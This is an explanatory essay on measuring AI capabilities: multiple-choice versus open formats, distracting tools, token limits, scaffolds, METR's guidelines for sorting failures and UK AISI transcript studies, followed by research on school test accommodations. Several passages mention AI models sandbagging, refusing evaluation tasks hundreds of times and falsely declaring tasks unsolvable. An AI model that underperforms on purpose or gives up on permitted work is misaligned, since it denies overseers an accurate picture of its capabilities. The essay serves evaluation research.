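Multiple-choice questions are usually easier than open ones, so failing one is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. But the options can also mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared the two formats on questions about audio recordings. Leaving aside partly correct open answers, models were right only in multiple choice in 19% of cases and right only in open answers in 6%. On one question, all five models gave the right answer in the open format, but four picked a more dramatic wrong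 option in multiple choice.

The best format depends on the danger being tested. A novice who asks for help with a weapon does not supply four options, so a model that can only recognise the right procedure is less useful to the novice than its multiple-choice score suggests. The UK AI Security Institute relies more on open-ended questions, partly for this reason. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) also describes reporting accuracy both across all questions and across only those the model attempted. The difference shows how much of a low score comes from questions the model did not attempt.

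### A tool that nobody needed

Unlike the experiments above, *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) kept the question and the way of answering it the same, and varied whether the model had a tool. The questions were 500 that the researchers wrote and that models could answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Each model answered once with no tool and once with a tool on a related subject that could not supply the answer. For example, a question about weather instruments came with a tool for looking up today's weather. The models were free to ignore the tool.

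Six models answered an average of 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Adding a short instruction that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer raised the average with the tool to 88.0%.

| Model | Correct, no tool (%) | Correct, tool offered (%) | Called the tool (%) | Correct, tool offered and instruction added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
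| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

Flash-Lite lost three quarters of its correct answers but rarely called the tool, so bad results from the tool cannot explain the loss. In one case it correctly named the anemometer when it had no tool, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's scope as a limit on what it could answer. Llama called the tool in 76% of trials, so unnecessary calls probably caused more of its loss.

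This is a clean test of interface failure because the no-tool condition first establishes, for each question, that the model has the knowledge. The only change after that is that the model is offered a tool the question does not require, so missing knowledge cannot explain a wrong answer. Most evaluators who see a low score have no such baseline and must infer what the model knows from the same answers they are trying to explain.

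The study is limited because each model saw each question once per condition, some questions were repeats, and the AI grader came from the same family as three of the models. Randomness can flip single answers, but the models lost 1,056 of their 2,945 correct answers, far too many to be explained by chance. The added instruction also made GPT-OSS 20B less likely to use a tool when it did need one.

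If a model does badly on chemistry questions with a command line attached, its developer can remove the command line and ask again to see whether the tool lowered the score. The developer can't do this in a hacking exercise, because the model has to act on a computer. The closest substitute is a control task, or a second tool that does the same job.

### Running out of room

Evaluators also limit how many tokens, or short chunks of text, a model may write, and a reasoning model may use thousands of them on hidden working. Chen first allowed 2,048 tokens for each free response, and some models used them all and returned an empty answer. Chen then raised the limit to 8,192 and later to 16,384. The number of questions with a usable answer from all 18 models rose from 29 to 79, out of 130. A grader that scored empty answers as wrong would have mistaken the effect of the token limit for a lack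 of knowledge. Time limits can also hide a model's ability. In a programming test, Chen tripled the official time limits because they suited C++, and correct programs in Python, a slower language, would otherwise have failed.

Limits on length were central to a public dispute in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The models had to list every move, and one wrong move meant failure.

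Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to near zero on larger ones, at around 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, though their output limits allowed more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

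Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had flaws. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, and the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Lawsen also estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks. The collapse came well before that, as Lawsen acknowledged, so the token limit cannot explain it. Lawsen suggested that the models were cutting long answers short, and cited one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did this with very high accuracy, though in few trials.

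Asking for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of moves, changes the skill being tested as well as the format. The program is a textbook exercise, and a model can know it without being able to carry out hundreds of moves by itself. The original results also suggest that stopping early doesn't fully explain the failures, because with 8 disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 50 of 255. Still, requiring a perfect list can make a small weakness look like total failure. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, completes all 255 moves in only about 8% of attempts.

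Later tests settled the River Crossing question and part of the Tower of Hanoi question. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of River Crossing, and the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long, but the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. They did not test the same model on writing out the full list of moves, but output length alone is unlikely to explain these failures.

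These models therefore did have trouble carrying out long, exact procedures without tools. But an AI agent with a computer can write and run the program, so in a test of such agents, listing moves by hand is at most an access skill. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more informative version of the puzzles, in which the model receives the strategy and has to write out each move and the resulting position. Researchers can then tell whether the model chose a bad move or lost track of the board.

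### The same model in different scaffolds

Agent tests add a scaffold, and few published experiments change the scaffold while keeping the same model. One that does is *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code for working 3D scenes. It tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each alone and inside its developer's coding scaffold (Claude Code and Codex CLI, respectively). As the number of steps in the scene grew, Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around 5 steps when it ran alone, but declined more gradually inside Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score alone fell to roughly a fifth of its short-task level at 13 steps, but held up best of all inside Codex CLI.

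An evaluator who tested the bare models on 13-step scenes would have underestimated what a user with ordinary software could get from them. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the instructions, the tools and the chance to see errors and try again. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists determining whether results are due to the scaffold or the model among the problems on which the field still needs to make progress. How much more a team could raise scores by spending weeks on the scaffold is a separate question about elicitation.

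### Knowledge that the written answer hides

Evaluators can sometimes test a model without having it write an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an evaluator can use these to calculate the probability of a whole sentence, as in Hu and Frank's grammar tests. This method is useful when there are a few fixed candidate answers of similar length and the model has learned the material but follows instructions poorly.

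Scoring a model by the probability it assigns to each answer option can also hide knowledge. Gemma 2 scored as low as 25% on school science by this method, while its written answers were about 90% correct. This is probably because a model trained for conversation tends to begin with a phrase such as "The answer is", so the probability of a bare option is weak evidence of which answer it would choose. Evaluators looking for hidden knowledge should try both methods and investigate any large difference.

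Researchers with access to the network itself can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open models in *Structured but Silent*. The probes predicted what kind of outside help a request called for, such as a lookup, a calculation or an action, and got all three parts of the classification right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The models did substantially worse when asked to write the classification themselves. The probes learned from 1,600 labelled examples while each prompt contained four, so some of the gap may reflect unfamiliar labelling rules. On requests with misleading wording, the probes beat the best text-based classifiers by about 20 points or more, so they did more than pick up on keywords.

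None of this helps much with long agent tasks. A hacking exercise has no short list of candidate answers, and many different sequences of commands would succeed. Even an expert model would give any particular sequence a tiny probability. If it gave each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the whole solution would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The right next command also depends on output from the target computer that the model has not seen yet. An evaluator could pause Model X at one step and compare the probabilities of a good and a bad command. That would test whether it recognises a good command, but not whether it can reach that step, recover from errors and finish the attack.

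### What has shrunk and what persists

Ordinary rewording now has little effect on the strongest models' scores. *CombEval* (2026) tested models on counting problems, each written in two equivalent ways, and gave credit only when a model solved both versions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.76% lower under this rule than on the original wording alone, while GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a smaller Gemini 3 model had larger drops. When GPT-5.5 gets one of these problems wrong, the wording is unlikely to be the cause.

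Progress is less even outside text. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score how well it followed an instruction. Paraphrasing the instruction still changed the scores the models gave, and larger models tended to be more sensitive. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent.

Strong models still do better when they choose an answer than when they produce one, but the gap has narrowed. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the gap averaged 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the older and weaker GPT-4o mini. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all 12 models did significantly worse on 2,576 medical questions when they had no options to choose from. Even the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model without options, fell sharply.

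It is harder to say how large the unneeded-tool effect is now, because Paturi and colleagues tested only models from 2025 and earlier. Two of the six models hardly reacted, so developers can evidently train models that avoid the problem. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than GPT-OSS 20B, lost a third of its answers. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a more capable model avoids the problem, and have to run the no-tool control on each new model. Scaffolds still matter, since the differences in *ExeWorldBench* appeared in two of the most capable models of 2026 and grew with the length of the task. Tests of autonomous hacking also consist of long tasks, so a low score on them needs more checking than a low score on short questions.

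## Reading transcripts to sort failures

When an agent fails a long task, the evaluator can look for the reason in the transcript, or log, which is a step-by-step record of the run. It usually contains the task instruction, the model's comments and any visible reasoning, its tool calls, and their results. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also want the log to include the grader's rules and decision, because the grader may have made the mistake.

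Suppose Model X submits the wrong string after 200 steps. The evaluator first checks whether the full instruction reached the model and described the tools correctly. This can take work, since the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that serves the model may each add instructions. Then the evaluator finds the point where the run went wrong and never recovered. At step 60, say, Model X printed the vulnerable program, but the scaffold cut the output short and the missing part contained the flaw. Model X spent its remaining steps attacking a harmless function. Finally, the evaluator compares the submitted string with the answer key by hand.

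The transcript suggests a cause, but confirming it takes an experiment. The evaluator restores the missing output and lets Model X continue from step 60 several times, because a single success or failure could be luck. If Model X usually finds the flaw and finishes, the shortened output caused the original failure. If it reads the whole program and still overlooks the flaw, the run would have failed even with the scaffold repaired.

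### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

In 2024 METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, published guidelines for sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them. Evaluators cannot try every improvement to a model, so they identify the failures that moderate effort would probably fix and adjust the score to account for them.

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's capability. A bug fix, a change to the scaffold or a small amount of training removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn what it is missing. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the current task, but the fix may do harm on other tasks.

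Bugs always count as spurious failures. A model's habits are harder to judge, and METR gives three tests for whether one is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and the errors it causes mostly go in the same direction. A model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are meets the third test, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates their difficulty doesn't, and no single instruction would correct it.

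Four examples show how the classes work, and how a small change in the facts can alter the answer.

| What happened | Class | Why | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's code accidentally cut off part of the task instruction | Spurious | It is a bug with a simple fix | If the scaffold shortens long text on purpose to save space, and an important detail gets lost, it is a tradeoff |
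| The model refused on ethical grounds | Spurious | A little fine-tuning would probably remove the refusal | If the model stopped because it correctly judged that it lacked the expertise, the failure is real |
| The model drew a wrong conclusion about a difficult technical concept | Real | There is no obvious fix | If it lacked a general fact, such as how its tools work, that one line in every prompt could supply, the failure is spurious |
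| The model checked each step so carefully that it ran out of tokens | Tradeoff | Less checking would help here but could cause errors on other tasks | If the evaluator set the limit too low by mistake, it is spurious; if the model misjudges costs in both directions, it is real |

A run that runs out of tokens can belong to any of the three classes, so the evaluator has to read more than the last few lines of the transcript.

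METR's division of failures into real and spurious does not match the distinction between missing capability and interface failure. METR counts a refusal as spurious even if the interface worked perfectly. It also acknowledges that a real failure may be due to a crude scaffold, if a better one would take a lot of work to design, so the label "real" doesn't establish that the model lacks the skill.

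### From development tasks to test tasks

Evaluators who repair one failure after another could end up with an agent that suits their test and nothing else. METR therefore has them do most of the repairs on separate development tasks:

1. They fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions and use tools, and give it a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the agent, they use the best one.
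2. They run the development tasks and work on the most important causes of failure. This includes an honest attempt to overcome the real failures, by training or by a better scaffold.
3. They repeat this until no spurious failures remain and they have addressed every major type of failure. They may also stop after the five biggest causes if new types keep appearing.
4. They run the test tasks, read every run that fell short of the best possible score, and correct the spurious failures. Remaining real failures count against the model. Tradeoffs can go either way: the evaluators may correct them like spurious failures, or fix the main ones during development and let the rest stand.

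When a failure is spurious, evaluators can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. A rerun gives the most direct evidence but takes the most computation. A patch preserves the work already done, though the person who makes it may give away part of the solution. Counting the run as a success requires no further work, but evaluators must assume that the model would have finished.

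An outside reviewer can then check that every remaining failure has a written explanation and is classified correctly. METR also lists signs that elicitation may have gone badly, including low success on easy tasks and scores that vary widely on a single task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. If the total falls after the evaluators redo runs, they may be trying to make the model look weak. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that any safety margin they added for further elicitation is large enough.

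METR hoped a small, experienced team could do all this within a month, but called the work labour-intensive. It described the recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure form natural groups and respond to fixes as expected.

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment since, though it would not be hard to design. One team would label a sample of failures as spurious or real, and another would spend equal effort trying to fix each one without seeing the labels. If the labels are accurate, the second team should fix more of the spurious failures than the real ones. The closest result is an informal estimate by METR's staff that, with earlier models, a little effort could fix about half of the failures they called spurious. So METR has used the label more broadly than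 its guidelines define it.

### METR's tests of o1

METR had little time to test OpenAI's first reasoning models in the same year. According to the September system card for o1-preview and o1-mini (OpenAI, 2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. Testing ended on 9 September.

In METR's tests with a basic scaffold, both o1 models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and o1-preview did worse than public models. But both seemed better than public models at planning and at writing code in one step. METR adapted the scaffold so that the o1 models advised other models, and the resulting agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. Many fixable failures remained when METR's access to the models ended, and METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures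 reflected fundamental limitations. METR reported that the o1 models had not exceeded the best public model, but that it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

The full o1 model produced a similar result. In the December card, OpenAI (2024) reported that METR had tested an earlier version of o1. With a tailored scaffold, the model performed about as well as people with two hours per attempt. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were still probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, and knowing this would have helped it fix these failures. The model had also solved a reasoning task that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR again declined to treat the score as a good upper bound.

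### Counts from later transcript studies

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a much larger study, *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*. It covers 6,390 attempts by nine models, which each tried 71 hacking exercises ten times. UK AISI staff read a sample of failed runs, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and then searched for particular phrases. They also had another language model label the messages from ten solved and ten unsolved exercises.

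The worst fault was visible in the transcript lengths. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals, which it usually entered into the answer submission tool. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the exercises that the model had not tried. The other problems varied by model.

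| Problem | Model | How common |
|---|---|---|
| A standard refusal phrase | B4 | 30% of transcripts |
| A standard refusal phrase | B5 | 10% of transcripts |
| A usage policy flag from the developer | B5 | 31% of transcripts |
| Declaring the task unsolvable, asking for more information or telling the user what to do | B1, B2, B3 | 20–60% of messages |
| Messages without the tool call that the scaffold asked for | B1, B2, B3 | More than 25% of messages |

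These are counts of symptoms, and some of them have several possible causes. A model may give up because of a habit that a better prompt would correct, or because the exercise is beyond it. Another model, A1, ended one attempt with a message that blamed its failure on missing program files. An evaluator has to check whether the files were there to tell whether the task had a bug or the model was at fault. UK AISI did not test which problems a different prompt or scaffold would fix.

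The refusal rate also depends on whether transcripts or messages are counted. The phrase search found refusals in a tenth of B5's transcripts, but the labelling model found almost none in B5's messages. One refusal among several hundred messages is enough for a transcript to count as containing a refusal, but it barely changes the share of messages that are refusals. The labelling model also covered only some of the exercises.

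Kirgis and colleagues traced failures back to faulty tasks. They examined results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written policy. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. AI judges then read the logs and the answer key, without seeing the grade, and decided whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked each question by hand.

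They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had inconsistencies with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Most or all of these would count as task bugs under METR's guidelines. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to pass five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the faults had hidden about half of the agents' capability, but their results support only a narrower claim. If the average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the sound half, it was 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6% on the faulty half. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never passed reliably would have raised the average about as much, even if those tasks were simply hard. The faults are probably real, since another team had independently found many of them. But the researchers excluded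 the faulty tasks instead of repairing and rerunning them, so it is unknown how many the agents would have passed.

Grading errors can matter even when the tasks are sound. In cases collected by Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug made METR's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 16% too low, and overly strict grading on a research benchmark made the result for Claude Opus 4.5 17% too low. Their collection also includes signs of sandbagging. Transcripts sometimes contain such signs, but evaluators need other tests to confirm them.

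### Whether the labels are right

People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so researchers increasingly have AI judges label them. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify more than 3,600 failures. The benchmark has coding and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, and the agent can ask a simulated person for help. On the database tasks without that help, the judge attributed 33 of Claude Opus 4.6's 40 tool-use failures to never making the decisive tool call, and 13 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 14 to incorrect calls, such as using the right tool with the wrong settings.

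When the judge labelled failures more than once, its agreement with itself was κ = 0.928. The κ statistic corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.928 is high. But it measures only whether the judge repeats its labels.

A judge can agree with itself perfectly and still be inaccurate. Suppose 50 of 100 failures are spurious, and a judge labels a failure spurious whenever the transcript contains a tool error. All 50 spurious failures contain one, but so do 30 of the 50 real failures, in which the model recovered from the error and later failed for lack of skill. The judge therefore labels 80 failures spurious and is right in only 70 of the 100 cases, so its agreement with the truth is κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50)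 = 0.40. It gives the same labels on every run, so its agreement with itself is κ = 1, and rerunning it would not expose the 30 errors.

To find such mistakes, researchers have to compare the judge's labels with labels from people. Trinh and colleagues did this for a different judge, which decided whether an agent's question deserved an answer. Two people labelled questions independently, and a third settled their disagreements. By these labels, 97% of the questions the judge accepted were relevant (its precision), and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones (its recall). For the failure labels, the researchers read random samples and revised the judge's instructions until they noticed no systematic disagreements. They didn't report how often those labels matched people's, so the error rate is unknown.

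A judge's instructions may fit the logs used to write them too closely, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people check labels on other logs. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also describes designing and validating an automated scanner in repeated rounds.

Even a correct label may not identify the cause of a failure. Suppose 40 of Model X's 100 runs contain a formatting error and four of those succeed, while 16 of the other 60 succeed. The success rates are 10% and 27%, so runs with the error succeed 0.375 times as often as runs without it. The error may have caused those failures, but it may also be more common in long runs, which tend to be on harder exercises. If formatting errors were just as common in successful runs, they would be a poor explanation for the failures. Kirgis and colleagues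 advise evaluators to compare successful and failed runs in this way first, to adjust for differences between tasks and models if they have enough data, and to avoid causal claims without an experiment.

Trinh and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, and it is better evidence of the cause than the labels their judge gave to individual failures. When the researchers supplied the missing information at the start, models solved 75–89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 4–24% when the models had to decide for themselves when to ask. A lack of information therefore explains most of the drop.

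As with failures to use tools well, whether these failures are spurious depends on what the test is for. METR's guidelines treat an ambiguous instruction as a task bug, but HiL-Bench adds ambiguity to test whether models notice it.

### How forgiving failures can inflate a score

Suppose an evaluator reads Model X's 80 failures and calls 56 of them spurious, the same 70% that METR estimated for o1. Counting all 56 as successes would raise the score from 20 to 76 out of 100, but that assumes nothing else would have stopped Model X in any of those runs. In the 44 runs without a spurious fault, it succeeded 20 times, or 45%. If it succeeded at the same rate in the other 56 runs once their faults were fixed, it would gain about 25 successes, for a total of about 45. If evaluators could fix only half of the faults, the total would be about 33.

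Reruns can also inflate the score, even when the repair does nothing, because the evaluator retried only the failures. If Model X had a 20% chance of solving each exercise, rerunning those 56 would add about 11 successes by luck. Rerunning all 100 exercises with the repaired software and using only the new results avoids this bias.

METR acknowledged that wrongly treating failures as spurious could overstate a model's capabilities. Its rules deliberately lean toward overstatement. An evaluator can forgive a failure by judging it easy to fix, but can alter and rerun a task after a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or if people now find the task significantly easier than before. Overstatement is the safer error when the finding is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If Model X stayed below the danger threshold with all 56 failures forgiven, mistakes about which of them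 were spurious could not overturn the finding, though a score of 76 would still be a poor estimate of how often Model X succeeds.

How evaluators score disputed runs can greatly change a published result. In 2026, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a person would need to do it. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, counting the disputed runs as successes pushed the estimate beyond 270 hours. METR calculated three figures under different scoring rules and considered none of them a robust measurement.

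## What research on test accommodations found

For decades, education researchers have changed how they give a test and checked whose scores rose, which can confirm why a test-taker failed. Most of these experiments have involved pupils who have disabilities or are still learning English.

A 12-year-old with dyslexia scores 45 out of 100 on a mathematics test full of word problems. She may not know the mathematics, or she may know it and lose marks because she misreads the questions or runs out of time. Mathematics is the target skill and reading is an access skill. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) points out that testers often take access skills for granted. They can therefore easily miss it when a weak access skill lowers a score. An accommodation removes the barrier without changing the target skill, as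 when someone reads the questions aloud and the pupil still has to do the mathematics.

In *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, Sireci, Li and Scarpati sort accommodations into four kinds. Changes to presentation include reading the test aloud, large print and simpler language. Changes to timing include extra time and splitting a test over several days. Changes to the response format let pupils dictate their answers, or write them in the question booklet instead of on a separate sheet. Changes to the setting include a separate room. Researchers have studied reading aloud and extra time the most.

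### Phillips's questions

In 1994, S. E. Phillips proposed five questions for testers to ask before they depart from standard conditions. Lovett, in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, gives updated versions, which in substance are:

1. Will the accommodation change the statistical properties of the test, such as its reliability or how well it predicts later performance?
2. Will it compromise measurement of the target skill?
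3. Would it also raise the scores of pupils without disabilities?
4. Can pupils with disabilities adapt to the standard conditions?
5. Is the process for deciding who gets the accommodation reliable and valid?

For the pupil with dyslexia, the second question is easy to answer if the test covers only mathematics, because hearing a question doesn't give away any of the answer. It is harder if the test is also meant to show whether pupils can extract a problem from written text. For extra time, the second question is whether speed is part of the skill. For a certification exam in a health-care profession, Lovett suggests asking content experts and the people who use the scores.

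The fifth question matters because well-meaning people can misjudge who needs help. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) cites a study in which teachers could not accurately identify the pupils who would benefit from having a test read aloud. Testers need data from many pupils to answer the first question, sometimes for individual test items. Most of the experiments address the third question.

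### The interaction hypothesis and differential boost

According to the interaction hypothesis, a valid accommodation raises the scores of pupils who face the barrier without changing other pupils' scores. If everyone gains, the accommodation may have made the test easier, and offering it only to some pupils would be unfair. Differential boost is a weaker requirement that allows both groups to gain, as long as the pupils who face the barrier gain more.

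A researcher needs four average scores to check either version, one for each of two groups under each of two conditions. The invented scores below show both versions for a mathematics test that someone reads aloud.

| Pupils | Standard test | Read aloud, if the interaction hypothesis holds | Read aloud, if there is only a differential boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dyslexia | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Without dyslexia | 65 | 65 | 70 |

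The size of the boost is the difference between the two gains:

boost = (gain of pupils with the barrier) − (gain of other pupils)

The difference is 15 − 0 = 15 points in the first case and 15 − 5 = 10 points in the second. A researcher who tested only the pupils with dyslexia would see a 15-point gain in both cases and could not tell how much of it came from an easier test.

The difference alone can also mislead. One study reported that simplified English was the most effective way to narrow the gap between native speakers and pupils learning English. Sireci and colleagues pointed out that the gap narrowed because the native speakers did worse on the simplified version, while the learners did not do substantially better. This counts as a boost under the formula, so researchers have to look at all four averages before they credit an accommodation with removing a barrier.

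### What the experiments found

Jack Fletcher and colleagues published some of the clearest support for the interaction hypothesis in 2006. They studied third-graders in Texas. Some had dyslexia and trouble decoding, or turning print into words, while the others decoded at an average level. The researchers randomly assigned pupils from both groups to take the same version of the state reading test under standard or accommodated conditions. The accommodated pupils took the test in two sessions and heard the proper nouns and comprehension questions read aloud. Only the pupils with decoding problems benefited from the accommodations, and their odds of passing rose sevenfold.

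When the odds of passing rise sevenfold, the pass rate rises by less than that. If 20% of these pupils would have passed the standard test, their odds of passing were 1 to 4. Multiplying by seven gives odds of 7 to 4, a pass rate of about 64%. That would still be a very large effect for a small change in how the pupils took the test.

The accommodated pupils got both changes, so the trial can't separate the effect of reading aloud from the effect of the second session. *Effects of a Bundled Accommodations Package on High-Stakes Testing* (Fletcher, Francis and colleagues, 2009) reports a follow-up with seventh-graders that could separate them. One group took the standard test, a second had parts read aloud on a single day, and a third had the same help over two days. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of reading aloud, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the extra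 day.

Few studies are this well controlled. Sireci and colleagues found more than 150 papers on accommodations, but only 38 analysed the effect on scores (the abstract says 40). Of those 38, 21 assigned pupils to conditions at random. The National Research Council, which had commissioned the review, tabulated 14 reports of experiments on pupils with disabilities. Six found an interaction, two found a partial one and six found none.

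The six negative results fall into two groups with different possible explanations. In two, pupils with and without disabilities both gained, so either the test became easier or the standard conditions had held everyone back. In the other four, the pupils with disabilities did not gain. Perhaps they did not face the barrier that the accommodation removed, or they faced it but also lacked the skill being tested.

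*A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Vanchu-Orosco, 2012) later pooled 119 effect sizes from 34 studies. An effect size is the change in score divided by the standard deviation, which allows comparison between tests with different scales. With accommodations, pupils with disabilities gained an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and pupils without disabilities gained 0.17. If scores follow a bell curve, these gains would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd and 57th, respectively.

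This supports differential boost, as Vanchu-Orosco concludes, but the boost is only 0.13 standard deviations. The peers' gain was also statistically significant, so the averages do not fit the strict interaction hypothesis. *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025) summarises several other meta-analyses, including Gregg and Nelson's on extra time and Buzick and Stone's on reading aloud.

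| Accommodation | Gain, pupils with disabilities | Gain, other pupils | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types (Vanchu-Orosco) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Extra time, pupils with learning disabilities (Gregg and Nelson) | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Reading aloud, mathematics tests (Buzick and Stone) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Buzick and Stone found no evidence of a differential boost from reading mathematics tests aloud. Their finding may not apply to the 12-year-old with dyslexia, because "pupils with disabilities" is a broad category and many of them read well enough. Cawthon, Ho and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores*, describe studies in which reading aloud helped poor readers more than skilled readers, and helped most on items that were hard to read. Fletcher's team chose pupils by the specific problem the accommodation addressed,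 which may be why their result was so clear.

Vanchu-Orosco's figures also suggest that the match between pupil and accommodation matters. The average gain from changes in presentation was 0.22 for all pupils with disabilities and 0.36 for those with learning disabilities. The type of accommodation accounted for only 7% of the variation in effect sizes, while characteristics of the pupils accounted for 22% and characteristics of the test for 35%. So there is probably no general answer to whether an accommodation such as reading aloud works.

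Having the test read aloud raised scores much more in reading, where Buzick and Stone found an average gain of 0.56 for pupils with disabilities. That gain is hard to interpret because reading aloud may turn a reading test into a listening test.

Newer research adds little to these estimates. *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations*, from NCEO, an American centre that tracks the field, found 13 eligible studies from 2024. Eight had fewer than 50 participants, and only six compared the effects of accommodations on scores. Researchers increasingly study how schools choose accommodations and what pupils and teachers think of them.

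### Why extra time often helps everyone

Cuff, Keys and colleagues (2025), in *Extra time in assessments*, reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Most found that extra time helped at least some students. Most often, students with disabilities gained more than others, but in some studies both groups gained about equally, and in several the students without disabilities gained more. In a few, only the students with disabilities gained, and occasionally neither group did.

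These results look contradictory, but differences in time limits could produce all of them. Suppose two pupils know the same material and correctly answer every question they reach on a 60-question test. The fluent reader answers one question a minute. The slow reader takes a minute and a half over each. Each pupil's score is then

score = the smaller of 60 and (questions per minute × minutes allowed)

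The table gives their scores under five standard time limits, and with 50% more time.

| Standard limit (minutes) | Fluent reader: standard → extra time | Slow reader: standard → extra time | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 | Neither |
| 60 | 60 → 60 | 40 → 60 | Only the slow reader |
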